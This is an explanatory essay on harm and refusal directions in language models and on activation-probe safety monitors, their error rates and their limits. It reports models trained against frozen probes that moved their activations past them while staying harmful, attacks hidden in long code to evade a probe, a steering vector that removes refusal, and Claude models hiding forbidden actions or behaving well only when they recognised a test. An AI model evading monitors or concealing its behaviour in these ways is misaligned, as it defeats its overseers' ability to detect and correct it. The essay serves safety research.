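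Unlike the last marker, however, the last request token differs from prompt to prompt, so a direction fitted there needs the final-token control. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also raises another explanation for the grouping at the marker, which clustering alone cannot rule out. If the model mistook a harmful request for a harmless one, it would answer the request, and the activation at the marker would lie among the harmless ones even if activations there represented harm.

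The harm direction is the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests at the last request token. The refusal direction comes from the last marker token. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between them. This is weak evidence that they represent different things, because a model could also represent the same thing along different directions at different token positions. Adding either direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, so this steering test doesn't show whether the two directions represent different things.

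### The reply-inversion experiment

To separate the two directions, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would produce different replies. They designed one as follows:

1. Turn the request into a description, such as "User wants to make a cake."
2. Ask whether the prompt could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
3. Steer the model along one of the directions and record its answer.

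In an ordinary conversation, a model that recognises harm responds with something like "Sorry, I cannot". In this test, the correct reply is "Certainly" if the prompt is harmful and "No" if it is harmless, even though "Certainly" usually begins a helpful answer and "No" sounds like a refusal. A direction that makes the model treat a prompt about a cake as harmful should therefore produce "Certainly", while one that only makes the model produce words of refusal should produce "No".

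The slides for the paper illustrate the results with two requests:

| Request | Answer without steering | Change | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Add the harm direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtract the harm direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Add the refusal direction | No |

The second row is not very informative by itself, because a direction with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". The last row is better evidence, because adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". Adding a direction that represented harm should, if anything, make the model more likely to classify a bomb as harmful.

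The harm direction passes a stricter test, because it has opposite effects on the model's words in the two tasks. Adding it to an ordinary harmless request produces a refusal, while adding it in the inversion task produces "Certainly". A direction that simply favoured refusing words or agreeing words could not produce both effects, but one that changes how the model assesses the request could.

It is less clear that the refusal direction represents refusal. In the comments on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader asked what "refusal rate" meant in the plot of this experiment, and the researchers confirmed that it was the share of "No" answers. The reader pointed out that a model that says "No" here has answered the question rather than refused to answer it. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by making the model produce words that convey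 refusal. If the question no longer specified the two answers, they expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No".

### Kinds of harm and the Latent Guard classifier

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harm directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. A model might therefore have several representations of harm that lead to the same kind of refusal. Shah and colleagues' 55 harm directions are nearly parallel, which seems to contradict this, but their shared harmless baseline could explain the similarity.

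Zhao and colleagues also turned the clusters into a classifier, Latent Guard, which labels a request harmful if its activation is closer to the harmful cluster than to the harmless one. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. On persuasion prompts, which surround a harmful request with arguments for answering it, Latent Guard was 75% accurate on Qwen2, while Llama Guard was 17.8% accurate.

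These prompts were all harmful, so the figures are detection rates, and a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it wasn't flagging everything. The test prompts had all jailbroken the model, so in three out of four of these persuasion cases the model answered a request even though its activation lay closer to the harmful cluster.

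Fine-tuning gives similar evidence. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the models' replies changed but the harm signal at the last token of the request stayed largely the same. If that signal were only an early sign of refusal, it should have weakened along with the refusals.

### What the experiments leave open

There is strong evidence that the harm direction differs from the refusal direction, but weaker evidence that it represents harm, because other concepts it might represent would produce the same results. If it represented dangerous topics, adding it to the request for a cake would make the model process the request as if it concerned poisons or explosives, and the model would reasonably answer "Certainly" when asked about harm. A direction that represented a breach of the developer's policy could have the same effect, since most forbidden requests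 could hurt someone.

The harmless requests that the model refused provide some evidence that the direction doesn't only detect alarming words. Models often refuse such requests because they contain words like "kill", as in a question about killing a computer process. If that is why the model refused these requests, a direction that only detected alarming words would have grouped them with the harmful requests, but their activations were closer to those of other harmless requests.

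A variation on reply inversion could test the other rival interpretations. The researcher would subtract the harm direction from the model's activations on a request to make a bomb, then ask separately whether the request concerns explosives, breaks the developer's rules, or could get someone hurt. If the direction represents likely injury, the model should stop saying that someone could get hurt but still say that the request concerns explosives. If it represents the topic, the answer about explosives should change too. Distinguishing injury from policy would also require requests that break a rule without endangering anyone, such as the one for a hit song's lyrics.

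Reply inversion also doesn't show that a model needs the direction in ordinary use. Showing that would require ablating the direction and then running the refit check. The model judges harm in this task because it is asked to, and it might use different information when it answers or refuses an ordinary request.

### Whether the mismatched prompts are misrepresentations

When the model answers a harmful request, the activation at the last request token still lies with those of other harmful requests. If the activation represents harm, it does so correctly and the failure comes later, so this is not the kind of error that Harding's misrepresentation criterion requires. The same is true when the model refuses a harmless request. In both cases the model doesn't act on the information, which is also evidence that the harm signal does not by itself determine the reply.

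The activations at the last marker token disagree with the labels, and the model acts in line with the activations. If these activations represented harm, they would be misrepresentations. Reply inversion counts against their representing harm, because adding the direction from that position generally does not make the model call a harmless request harmful. If they instead carry an instruction to decline, their disagreement with the labels is not a misrepresentation.

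Zhao and colleagues created the clearest misrepresentation in these experiments by adding the harm direction to the activation for the cake request. The activation then resembles that of a harmful request, and the model's answer is that the cake request could cause harm. The activation misrepresents the request, which leads to the wrong answer. The case is artificial, but Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible in principle. The case still doesn't show whether the activation represents harm or a dangerous topic, because the activation would be equally wrong either way.

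Some jailbreaks may be natural cases of misrepresentation. The refusal signal was low for jailbreak prompts overall, but the harm signal stayed high for only some of them. The candidates are harmful prompts that have a low harm score and that the model answers. To confirm one, a researcher would have to correct the activation, as in Harding's test, and see whether the model then refused.

### How harm leads to refusal

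Later studies mostly support the separation and add detail about how harm and refusal are connected. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) used dictionary features instead of directions fitted to labels. It found separate sets of features for harm and refusal in two open chat models, and changing the harm features affected the refusal features.

In August 2026, Kompella and Mahajan compared harm and refusal in Sarvam-30B using matched pairs of malicious and harmless prompts, so their harm direction is less likely to reflect a difference in topic. They computed a refusal direction separately, from activations at the point where the model had either refused or complied. The two directions were nearly at right angles in every layer, with an average cosine of at most 0.10 in absolute value. The difference between refused and answered prompts along the harm direction was modest and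 peaked at layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal grew from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer.

The harm direction can still affect refusal when the two directions are at right angles, because later layers can turn a signal along one direction into a signal along another. Kompella and Mahajan tested this with Indian-language malicious prompts that the model had answered. Adding the harm direction once, at layer 10, made a refusal word about 5.5 times as likely in a readout at that layer, but the effect had vanished by the output. Adding it again for every token the model generated led the model to refuse 65% of the malicious prompts and 4% of the harmless ones. With a random direction of the same length, it refused about 13% of the malicious prompts.

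The harm signal can therefore cause refusal in this model, but only gradually, as the model writes. This may be because Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers. Kompella and Mahajan did not test this part of the account on another model. Their refusal direction produced at most one refusal in five attempts, so it may reflect refusal rather than cause it.

The apparent separation between the harm and refusal directions also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the cosine between them peaked around layer 12 and was lowest between layers 20 and 28. A researcher who fitted a harm direction at layer 12 would get a vector with a large component of the refusal direction. In Sarvam-30B, by contrast, the two directions were nearly at right angles throughout. Differences in method may explain some of this discrepancy. Chua and colleagues computed both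 directions from the same harmful and harmless prompts, so any information about harm that persists at the later token would appear in both. Kompella and Mahajan instead used the model's actual decisions to compute their refusal direction.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that refusal can disappear even when the model's earlier layers process the request normally. They computed a direction for a compliant persona, a character that gives users whatever they ask for, and added it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. On 313 forbidden prompts, the refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. However, 56.2% of the replies were incoherent or only partly leaked harmful information, so the model did not become fully helpful.

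Steering at layer 20 cannot change how earlier layers process the prompt, so any harm score read from the prompt in those layers is the same with and without the persona. A researcher who used refusal to measure whether the model recognises harm would report an almost complete failure, even though the early harm signal had not changed.

Zhong and Li also conclude that the persona ordinarily acts as a gate on refusal in late layers, but their experiment gives firmer support to the claim that refusal can fail late. They added the persona direction at layer 20. Removing it at the same layer restored the refusal rate to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%, but removing the persona there mostly cancelled their own change. Removing it at layer 22, after the model had processed the altered activation for two more layers, restored the rate to 85.9%, which is better evidence.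 Removing it at layer 18 did almost nothing, but it could hardly have had an effect there because they added the persona later.

### Harm directions during training

If a harm direction exists before a model learns to refuse, it is less likely to represent refusal or the developer's policy. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace followed harm directions through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from random initial weights to the finished chat model. They computed a difference of means for each of seven categories, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violation, using 1,000 harmful prompts per category and ordinary instructions as the harmless baseline.

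The AUROC was very high even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing, so the researchers suspected that the directions were detecting particular words. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories but stayed close to 1 for violence and privacy. When the harmless test prompts were Wang and colleagues' cleaned versions of harmful ones, the untrained model scored near chance and the score rose during training, which is a more believable result for a model learning to distinguish harmful requests.

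The seven directions never merged. Violence, drugs and weapons, financial crime, and non-violent crime stayed fairly close together, privacy stayed apart, and hate speech and discrimination lay in between. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm directions vary by category. But some of this arrangement was already present in the untrained model, so it may partly reflect the words used in each category.

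Maruyama and Pace then added directions from six checkpoints to the finished chat model. The earliest ones made its output incoherent or had no reliable effect on refusals. Directions from about step 100,000 of pretraining onwards modestly changed the refusal rate in the expected way, and those from after safety training had a much stronger effect. Something in the pretrained model's harm direction is therefore connected to refusal in the finished model, even though the pretrained model had not yet been trained to refuse. This is some evidence against the view that the direction represents only the developer's policy. It doesn't show whether the direction represents harm or dangerous topics, which a model would also learn about from ordinary text.

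In the steering tests, adding the directions could push refusals close to 100%, but subtracting them lowered refusals only slightly below the normal rate of about 31%. Because the test prompts included harmless questions, the rate had less room to fall than to rise, but this doesn't explain why it fell so little. Maruyama and Pace suggest that harm is only one cause of refusal. Alternatively, the model may have other copies of the information that subtracting one direction doesn't remove.

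### Harm pressure

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary study in which harm affected a model's answers without causing an open refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions in the study. When researchers added a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They call this effect harm pressure.

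The model still represented which option was correct. In about 93% of cases, an internal feature that marks correct answers was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. The error arose in attention, which normally copies information from the correct option to the position where the model writes its answer. Harm features on the options and a "refuse and redirect" feature at the answer position together reduced attention to the correct option, so the model often picked the wrong one.

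The researchers changed these features to see how much each contributed:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% |
| With the harmful statement | 48.1% |
| With the statement, refuse-and-redirect suppressed | 93% |
| With the statement, harm feature suppressed on the correct option | No consistent recovery |
| With the statement, harm feature strengthened on the wrong option | 81% |

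The last row shows a surprising result. Strengthening the harm feature on the wrong option made the model more accurate, because it drew attention away from that option and left more for the correct one. The harm feature therefore influences the answer by a route that also involves a separate refusal feature, as the separation predicts. It also affects something other than open refusal, which a concept of harm should do but a mere trigger for declining need not.

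Suppressing the harm feature did not restore accuracy, which leaves open whether the model needs that feature. Anthropic suggests that information about harm may be spread over more features and layers than information about refusal, so that suppressing one feature leaves enough of the information elsewhere. The researchers also found effects that their features did not capture.

Before chat training, the pretrained model answered every question correctly, even with the harmful statement included. A link between harm and withholding an answer therefore either formed during later training or existed earlier without affecting these questions. The "harm" label may also be inaccurate. The researchers identified such features by their activity on harmful phrases, so the features could be detecting harm, dangerous topics or alarming language.

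## What the name licenses in a safety monitor

Giving a feature the wrong name is a problem for someone explaining how a model works, but not necessarily for a company that only wants to block dangerous conversations. If the company uses a probe as a filter, it can measure how many harmful and harmless conversations the probe flags in its own traffic. A probe that detects only a correlate of harm is good enough as long as the correlation holds in that traffic.

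The name matters when people draw conclusions that the monitor's test results don't support. They may expect the monitor to catch kinds of harm that the tests didn't include. After an incident, they may say that the model "knew" a request was harmful because the request scored high. They may treat a conversation as safe because it raised no alert.

### How many alerts are right

A monitor's value depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and that a monitor catches 95% of them and flags 0.5% of the rest. It flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and 495 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so about 66% of its alerts (950 of 1,445) are correct.

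Now suppose that 5% of the traffic is harmless but uses alarming words, and that the monitor flags 40% of that portion. Tsatsos's probes falsely flagged up to about 40% of safe prompts that sounded harmful.

| Conversations | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Other harmless | 94,000 | 470 |

About 28% of the alerts (950 of 3,420) are now correct. The monitor catches as much harm as before, but reviewers have more than twice as many alerts to read. An engineer who tested it only on harmful prompts and small talk would have found the 0.5% false-alarm rate but not the 40% rate.

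If scores for harmful and harmless conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a filter needs an AUROC of about 0.9986 to catch 95% of harmful conversations while flagging only 0.5% of harmless ones. At the same false alarm rate, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.983 would catch about two-thirds of harmful conversations, and one with an AUROC of 0.70 would catch about 3%.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes filters that classify text instead of activations. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Real traffic is the right population for estimating how often users will notice the filters, but this figure doesn't show how many of the extra refusals were mistakes or how many harmful conversations the filters missed.

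### Activation monitors at AI companies

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports the research behind probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. To set the cut-off, the researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security question. They therefore accepted flagging some students and defenders to avoid flagging other users.

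The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.71% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. It missed 8.58% of short attack prompts. If 1% of traffic were attacks and 5% were such security questions, about 48% of the alerts would be right. If only 0.1% were attacks, about 8% of the alerts would be right.

Long prompts caused the most striking failure. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks, but 99.13% of attacks that the researchers placed among large amounts of code. Averaging explains much of this. If 20 tokens score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 1 in a 200-token prompt and about 0.0002 in a 900,000-token prompt.

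Another version trained the linear probe in the same way but used the highest running average of the token scores. It missed only 1.73% of the long attacks but flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The change in how the monitor combined token scores accounted for most of the difference in results. Neither result would be good evidence of whether the probe's direction represents harm.

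The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network and takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts. Prompts with inconclusive scores can be sent to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

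Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) proposes linear probes that read every layer to detect harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers set the cut-off to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats. A probe for one open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small language model used as a separate classifier. Performance fell when the probes read fewer layers.

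Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, is meant to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless reply to it. An alert should start when the user asks for help with an attack, stop if the model refuses, and start again if the model later helps. The researchers therefore divided long records of agents at work into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled every chunk separately.

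The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The researchers set both to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless records. A 5% false alarm rate on ordinary traffic would be far too high for most services. If 1% of traffic were harmful, false alarms would outnumber correct alerts by about five to one.

In the name "harm score", "harm" means what the company's cyber policy counts as harmful. A language model labelled the chunks by answering a fixed set of questions about that policy, under which deploying a worm is always harmful but scanning a network is harmful only when the purpose is offensive. If the model was unsure of an answer and the possible answers led to different verdicts, the chunk received no label, so the 93.1% leaves out many of the least clear cases. There is no reason to expect the probe to recognise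 a poisoning or a fraud, although both are harmful in the ordinary sense.

These monitors also differ in form from a harm direction. The Gemini probe is nonlinear, Anthropic's combines many layers, and Reflection AI's updates an internal state as it processes its input. Their success shows that activations are useful for catching misuse, but not that any single direction represents the model's concept of harm.

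### A harmful request is not an unsafe reply

*Latent Safety Probes* also centers on the distinction between request and reply. Li and colleagues trained separate probes to predict whether a request is harmful and whether the model's response will be unsafe. Both probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

In one example, a user asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model declined. The request scored 0.998 for harmful input and 0.069 for an unsafe response, and both scores were right. A company would need the input score to find abusive users and the response score to stop dangerous answers.

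A probe for harmful requests can seem to predict unsafe responses because harmful requests cause most of them. Suppose that half of 1,000 requests are harmful, and that the model responds unsafely to half of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. A perfect detector of harmful requests would rank every unsafe case above the 500 harmless requests, but it would do no better than chance at ranking unsafe cases above the 250 harmful requests that the model handled safely. Its AUROC for unsafe responses would be (500 + 125)/750, or about 0.83, without any information about how the model will respond.

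Li and colleagues' response probe did better than that. On Llama, its AUROC was 0.983 overall and 0.973 among harmful requests alone, where the probe could not rely on the harm of the request to separate the classes. The overall scores were 0.938 on Gemma, 0.899 on Mistral and 0.889 on Qwen3. However, language models judged which responses were unsafe, so any mistake they shared would affect these scores.

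Calling a probe a harm probe may be poorly justified even if it predicts unsafe responses well. The probe reads activations at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that they group by whether the model will refuse, so it could be detecting that the model is about to refuse. It would then be well suited to stopping dangerous answers but would be poor evidence of what the model recognised about the request.

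### How the comparison changes the result

A monitor's value also depends on what the company would use instead. In earlier experiments, Li and colleagues compared probes to a list of 16 patterns for recognising refusals and to language models trained as safety judges. The table gives the probes' lead in AUROC, averaged over models.

| What the probes predicted | Alternative | Probes' lead |
|---|---|---|
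| The study's main safety label | Refusal patterns | +0.385 |
| Harmful request | Highest score from three judges | +0.08 |
| Harmful request | Best single judge | +0.018 |
| Unsafe response | Highest score from three judges | −0.01 |
| Unsafe response | Best single judge | −0.010 |

The probes' largest lead, over the refusal patterns, is the least informative because those patterns did worse than guessing on the chat models, with an AUROC between 0.312 and 0.487. Compared with good judges, the probes were slightly better at recognising harmful requests and no better at predicting unsafe responses. That small lead is uncertain because the researchers chose the best of three probe types using the test results.

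In another comparison, a simple measurement could explain the probes' apparent success. When the model adopted different personas, the probes outperformed their usual alternative by 0.204, but response length alone had an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama. Only Mistral's probe outperformed length, by 2.5 points.

### Eleven checks on a monitor

Li and colleagues turn these concerns into eleven requirements, which they call gates. Eight cover prediction, two cover claims about the model's mechanism, and one records how scores respond to interference but sets no pass mark.

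| Gate | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Data | The contrasting examples express the intended concept |
| Layer | The chosen layer is in the middle or late part of the model, and the results for other layers are available |
| Shortcut | Paraphrasing lowers AUROC by less than 15 points |
| Transfer | AUROC is at least 0.75 on a new category of harm |
| Length | Matching lengths changes the result by no more than 5 points, or a correction removes the effect of length |
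| Natural traffic | AUROC is at least 0.70 on real conversations |
| Input only | The probe beats one that reads only the model's initial encoding of the text by at least 10 points |
| Permutation | The result exceeds what permuted labels produce |
| Obfuscation | How far interference changes the score |
| Triangulation | Three causal methods agree on which prompts show large effects |
| Specificity | Ablating the direction does little damage to other abilities |

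The list is useful because it requires different evidence for different claims. An investigator has to consider the causal gates, but a company that wants a filter can ignore them. Passing a gate may establish less than its name suggests, and the researchers chose the pass marks themselves. An AUROC of 0.70 on real conversations would leave most filters almost useless, as the bell-curve example showed.

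A monitor can also pass a gate despite having the fault the gate was meant to find. In the earlier experiments, the evaluation prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels. Paraphrasing changed the requests but not the numbers, so the shortcut test could not detect a probe that relied on them. The response-prediction study removed this clue. In the original experiments, five of the eight predictive gates passed within the scope of their tests, and three had incomplete or mixed evidence.

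### New kinds of harm

People expect a harm monitor to catch harms its designers did not include. The transfer gate therefore tests the probe on a new category of harm, which is more relevant than another sample of familiar prompts. But one new category is limited evidence. A probe that transfers from bomb-making to poisoning may be detecting requests for instructions about weapons, and could miss a parent's question about giving honey to a baby.

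If the probe really detected likely injury, we would have reason to expect it to succeed in all three cases, and we could use its name to predict how it would handle untested requests. Being able to make such predictions is the main practical advantage of knowing what a direction represents. Accuracy on the original requests is not enough to justify them.

Even if the direction is named correctly, the monitor could still fail, because the model may be wrong about what is dangerous. A company that wants to catch the question about honey needs the monitor to track real danger rather than the model's assessment of it.

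### Saying that the model knew

A score of 0.998 on the domestic violence request doesn't by itself show that the model knew the request was harmful. The model's refusal makes that claim more plausible, but the model could also have refused because of the topic or particular words.

Suppose the model had instead produced the violent text. To conclude that it recognised the danger and ignored it, an investigator would have to show that the score represented harm and that the model could use this information when it responded to that request. Such cases may exist, since Latent Guard detected many requests that the models answered anyway.

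Li and colleagues' causal tests show how difficult the last step is. For each prompt, they used three methods to measure the effect of intervening on the activations. The first adds the direction found by logistic regression. The second, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate how replacing an activation would change the output. The third, distributed alignment search, looks for a direction along which swapping values between prompts has the intended effect.

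The researchers then compared how the three methods ranked prompts by effect size. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.6 between every pair of methods, and all four model families failed. Attribution patching's rankings were almost unrelated to those of the other two methods, with correlations between −0.20 and +0.05. The other two correlated with each other at 0.44 to 0.80, but they are closely related linear methods, so their agreement is less persuasive.

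An investigator could therefore reach different conclusions about the same prompt by choosing a different method. The methods may measure different things, or attribution patching may estimate the effects badly, so the disagreement doesn't show that the direction has no effect. Li and colleagues have not established how closely the methods should agree when a direction does have an effect. Until someone does, an investigator who claims that a model knew about a particular danger needs to support the claim with an intervention they can justify for that case.

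Companies already need answers to such questions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic's investigations of Claude models that attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which can't be determined from a filter's error rates.

Anthropic has also developed a way to describe activations without choosing a label such as harm in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn an activation into a written description and another to reconstruct the activation from it. Training rewarded the pair more for closer reconstructions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being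 tested, though it had not said so.

A written description can suggest possibilities that a harm score would miss, but it needs supporting evidence just as the score does. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward a faithful description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. An investigator would need similar support before repeating a description's claim that the model recognised a request as dangerous.

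### What silence is worth

The absence of an alert can be strong evidence that a conversation is harmless if the measured error rates apply. In the first base-rate example, the monitor misses 50 harmful conversations and raises no alert on 98,505 harmless ones. A conversation with no alert therefore has about a 0.05% chance of being harmful, compared with 1% before monitoring.

The result changes if the traffic contains a kind of harm that the monitor rarely recognises. If it catches only 20% of the 1,000 harmful conversations, it misses 800, and the chance that an unflagged conversation is harmful is about 0.8%, barely lower than before the monitor ran. The operator can't tell from the absence of a flag which catch rate applies. Deliberate pressure can also degrade a monitor's scores.

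Reviewing alerts cannot reveal missed cases, so the operator has to examine conversations that the monitor did not flag. This takes a large sample. If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of unflagged conversations are harmful. In the first example, that would allow nearly 300 missed cases alongside the 950 that the monitor caught, so its true catch rate could be as low as about 76%.

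The probe selected for Gemini missed 26.25% of attacks that began with harmless or ambiguous questions and became malicious over several turns, compared with 8.58% of short attacks. A company that had tested the probe only on short attacks would have been too confident that unflagged conversations were harmless.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new, and their effectiveness and limits are not well understood. Lindsey explains that companies may still rely more on activation monitors because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more of what leads to an action. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line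 of defence.

### Deception probes

The name matters even more for a deception monitor. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect when a model is being strategically deceptive. Such a probe is meant to detect something about the model's own behaviour, unlike a monitor of harmful requests.

Reviewers can often identify a request for a bomb recipe from the text alone, but labeling deception can also require evidence of what the model believes, because a model can give a false answer by mistake or use a true one to mislead. MASK, an honesty benchmark, elicits the model's belief separately and checks whether its answer under pressure contradicts that belief.

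Without such evidence, a probe that detected false statements could look accurate in tests where most false statements were lies. It would then flag a model's factual mistakes as deception. That error might be acceptable in a filter that sends answers to a human reviewer, but it would not be in an investigation into whether a model intended to mislead its developers.

Li and colleagues' point about comparisons applies here too. They cite Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), who measure how much a deception monitor improves when it can read activations as well as the model's outputs. If the improvement is small, a high score for the activation probe is no reason to think it has found anything that isn't already evident from the text.

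### Checking again after further training

Companies continue to train models after fitting probes to them, and this training can change a direction's meaning or effect while its name stays the same. In the two-entry example, suppose a developer trains the model to lower the score of its harmful replies, using a frozen direction of (0.6, 0.8) and a cut-off of 3.9. Training could move the average harmful activation from (4, 5) to (4, 1), which would reduce the score from 6.4 to 3.2, below the cut-off. The entry for danger would still be 4, and the replies could be as harmful as before.

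If the developer then refitted the probe, with the harmless average still at (1, 1), the difference of means would point along (1, 0). The new probe would detect danger. The model could no longer avoid detection by changing bluntness, so further training against this probe would have to change the danger entry.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this idea on a Llama 3 model that had lost its ability to refuse and on a Mistral model without safety training. The researchers fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies. At each step, the model wrote new replies, the probes scored their activations, and training penalised scores that were not clearly on the harmless side. Another penalty discouraged changes to the model's answers on ordinary tasks.

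With frozen probes, the models learned to move their activations across the boundary while keeping much of the harmful behaviour. When the researchers updated the probes after each change to the model, harmful compliance fell substantially. A monitor that kept using the original probe could therefore have indicated success while much of the harmful behaviour remained.

The improved models rarely refused, and often treated a harmful request as harmless instead. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, for example, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" could be a very flavourful dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A low harm score for that reply would be correct, but it would be wrong to infer that the request was harmless too. We also can't tell from the reply alone whether the model misunderstood the word or had learned to avoid its dangerous meaning.

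A new probe fitted after training detected harmful text about as well as one fitted to the original model. The researchers conclude that the method preserves oversight, but the result shows only that the activations still carry the information. The model may use it differently. The result helps a company that refits its monitors, but not one that keeps the old probe.

Training that doesn't target a probe can matter too. Fine-tuning can leave an old probe with the wrong cut-off, as in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. Later training also changed how a harmful statement affected Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers.

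After each substantial round of training, a company should measure the monitor's error rates again and repeat the edits that test for correlates such as phrasing. If anyone relies on claims about what the model knew, researchers must also repeat the interventions. A new probe with a high AUROC can replace a failed filter, but the causal evidence for the old direction does not automatically apply to the new one.

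### The case for judging monitors by prediction alone

Some researchers think that debates about what a direction represents distract from more useful measurements. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argues for choosing a practical goal and judging methods by their success on a measurable task that resembles it. His team at Google DeepMind had spent much of 2024 trying to break activations into understandable parts. When it started testing on practical tasks, it found that simple probes and steering vectors worked better for detecting or changing a concept researchers already had in mind.

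In one of Nanda's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it could tell it was being tested. Researchers subtracted an evaluation-awareness direction, computed from a single pair of prompts. This seemed to stop the model from treating the situation as a test, so the researchers could examine its behaviour again without a complete account of how it represented testing.

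This argument is strong when the monitor is used as a filter. A company that knows the monitor's error rates on current traffic can decide whether to use it, even if philosophers disagree about what it represents. Requiring proof that a probe represents harm before anyone uses it might delay a safeguard that takes little compute, with no practical benefit.

But a probe's measured accuracy depends on the examples a company tests. Klein's probes for telling surgeons from nurses were equally accurate but differed in their sensitivity to gender, which would matter if the mix of men and women changed. A company that knew about this sensitivity would know which new examples to test.

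A defender of the pragmatic approach can rightly reply that the company can measure this sensitivity too, with edits like Klein's. But this makes the disagreement much smaller, because both sides then want tests that distinguish the target from its correlates. A clear idea of what the name means helps to decide which tests do that.

An evaluation-awareness direction needs the same care because, as Noël found, it depends heavily on the wording of the prompts used to derive it. Successful steering can justify using the vector in the experiment where it worked, but not using its score to report that another model knew it was being tested.

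Nanda sees uses for interpretability beyond prediction. If a model inserted a serious security flaw into monitoring code, the cause might be confusion or something more worrying, and he argues that people would need a rigorous account of what happened and why. A monitor with excellent error rates could have raised the alert, but developers could not tell from its score whether to correct a misunderstanding or respond to a deliberate act. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.
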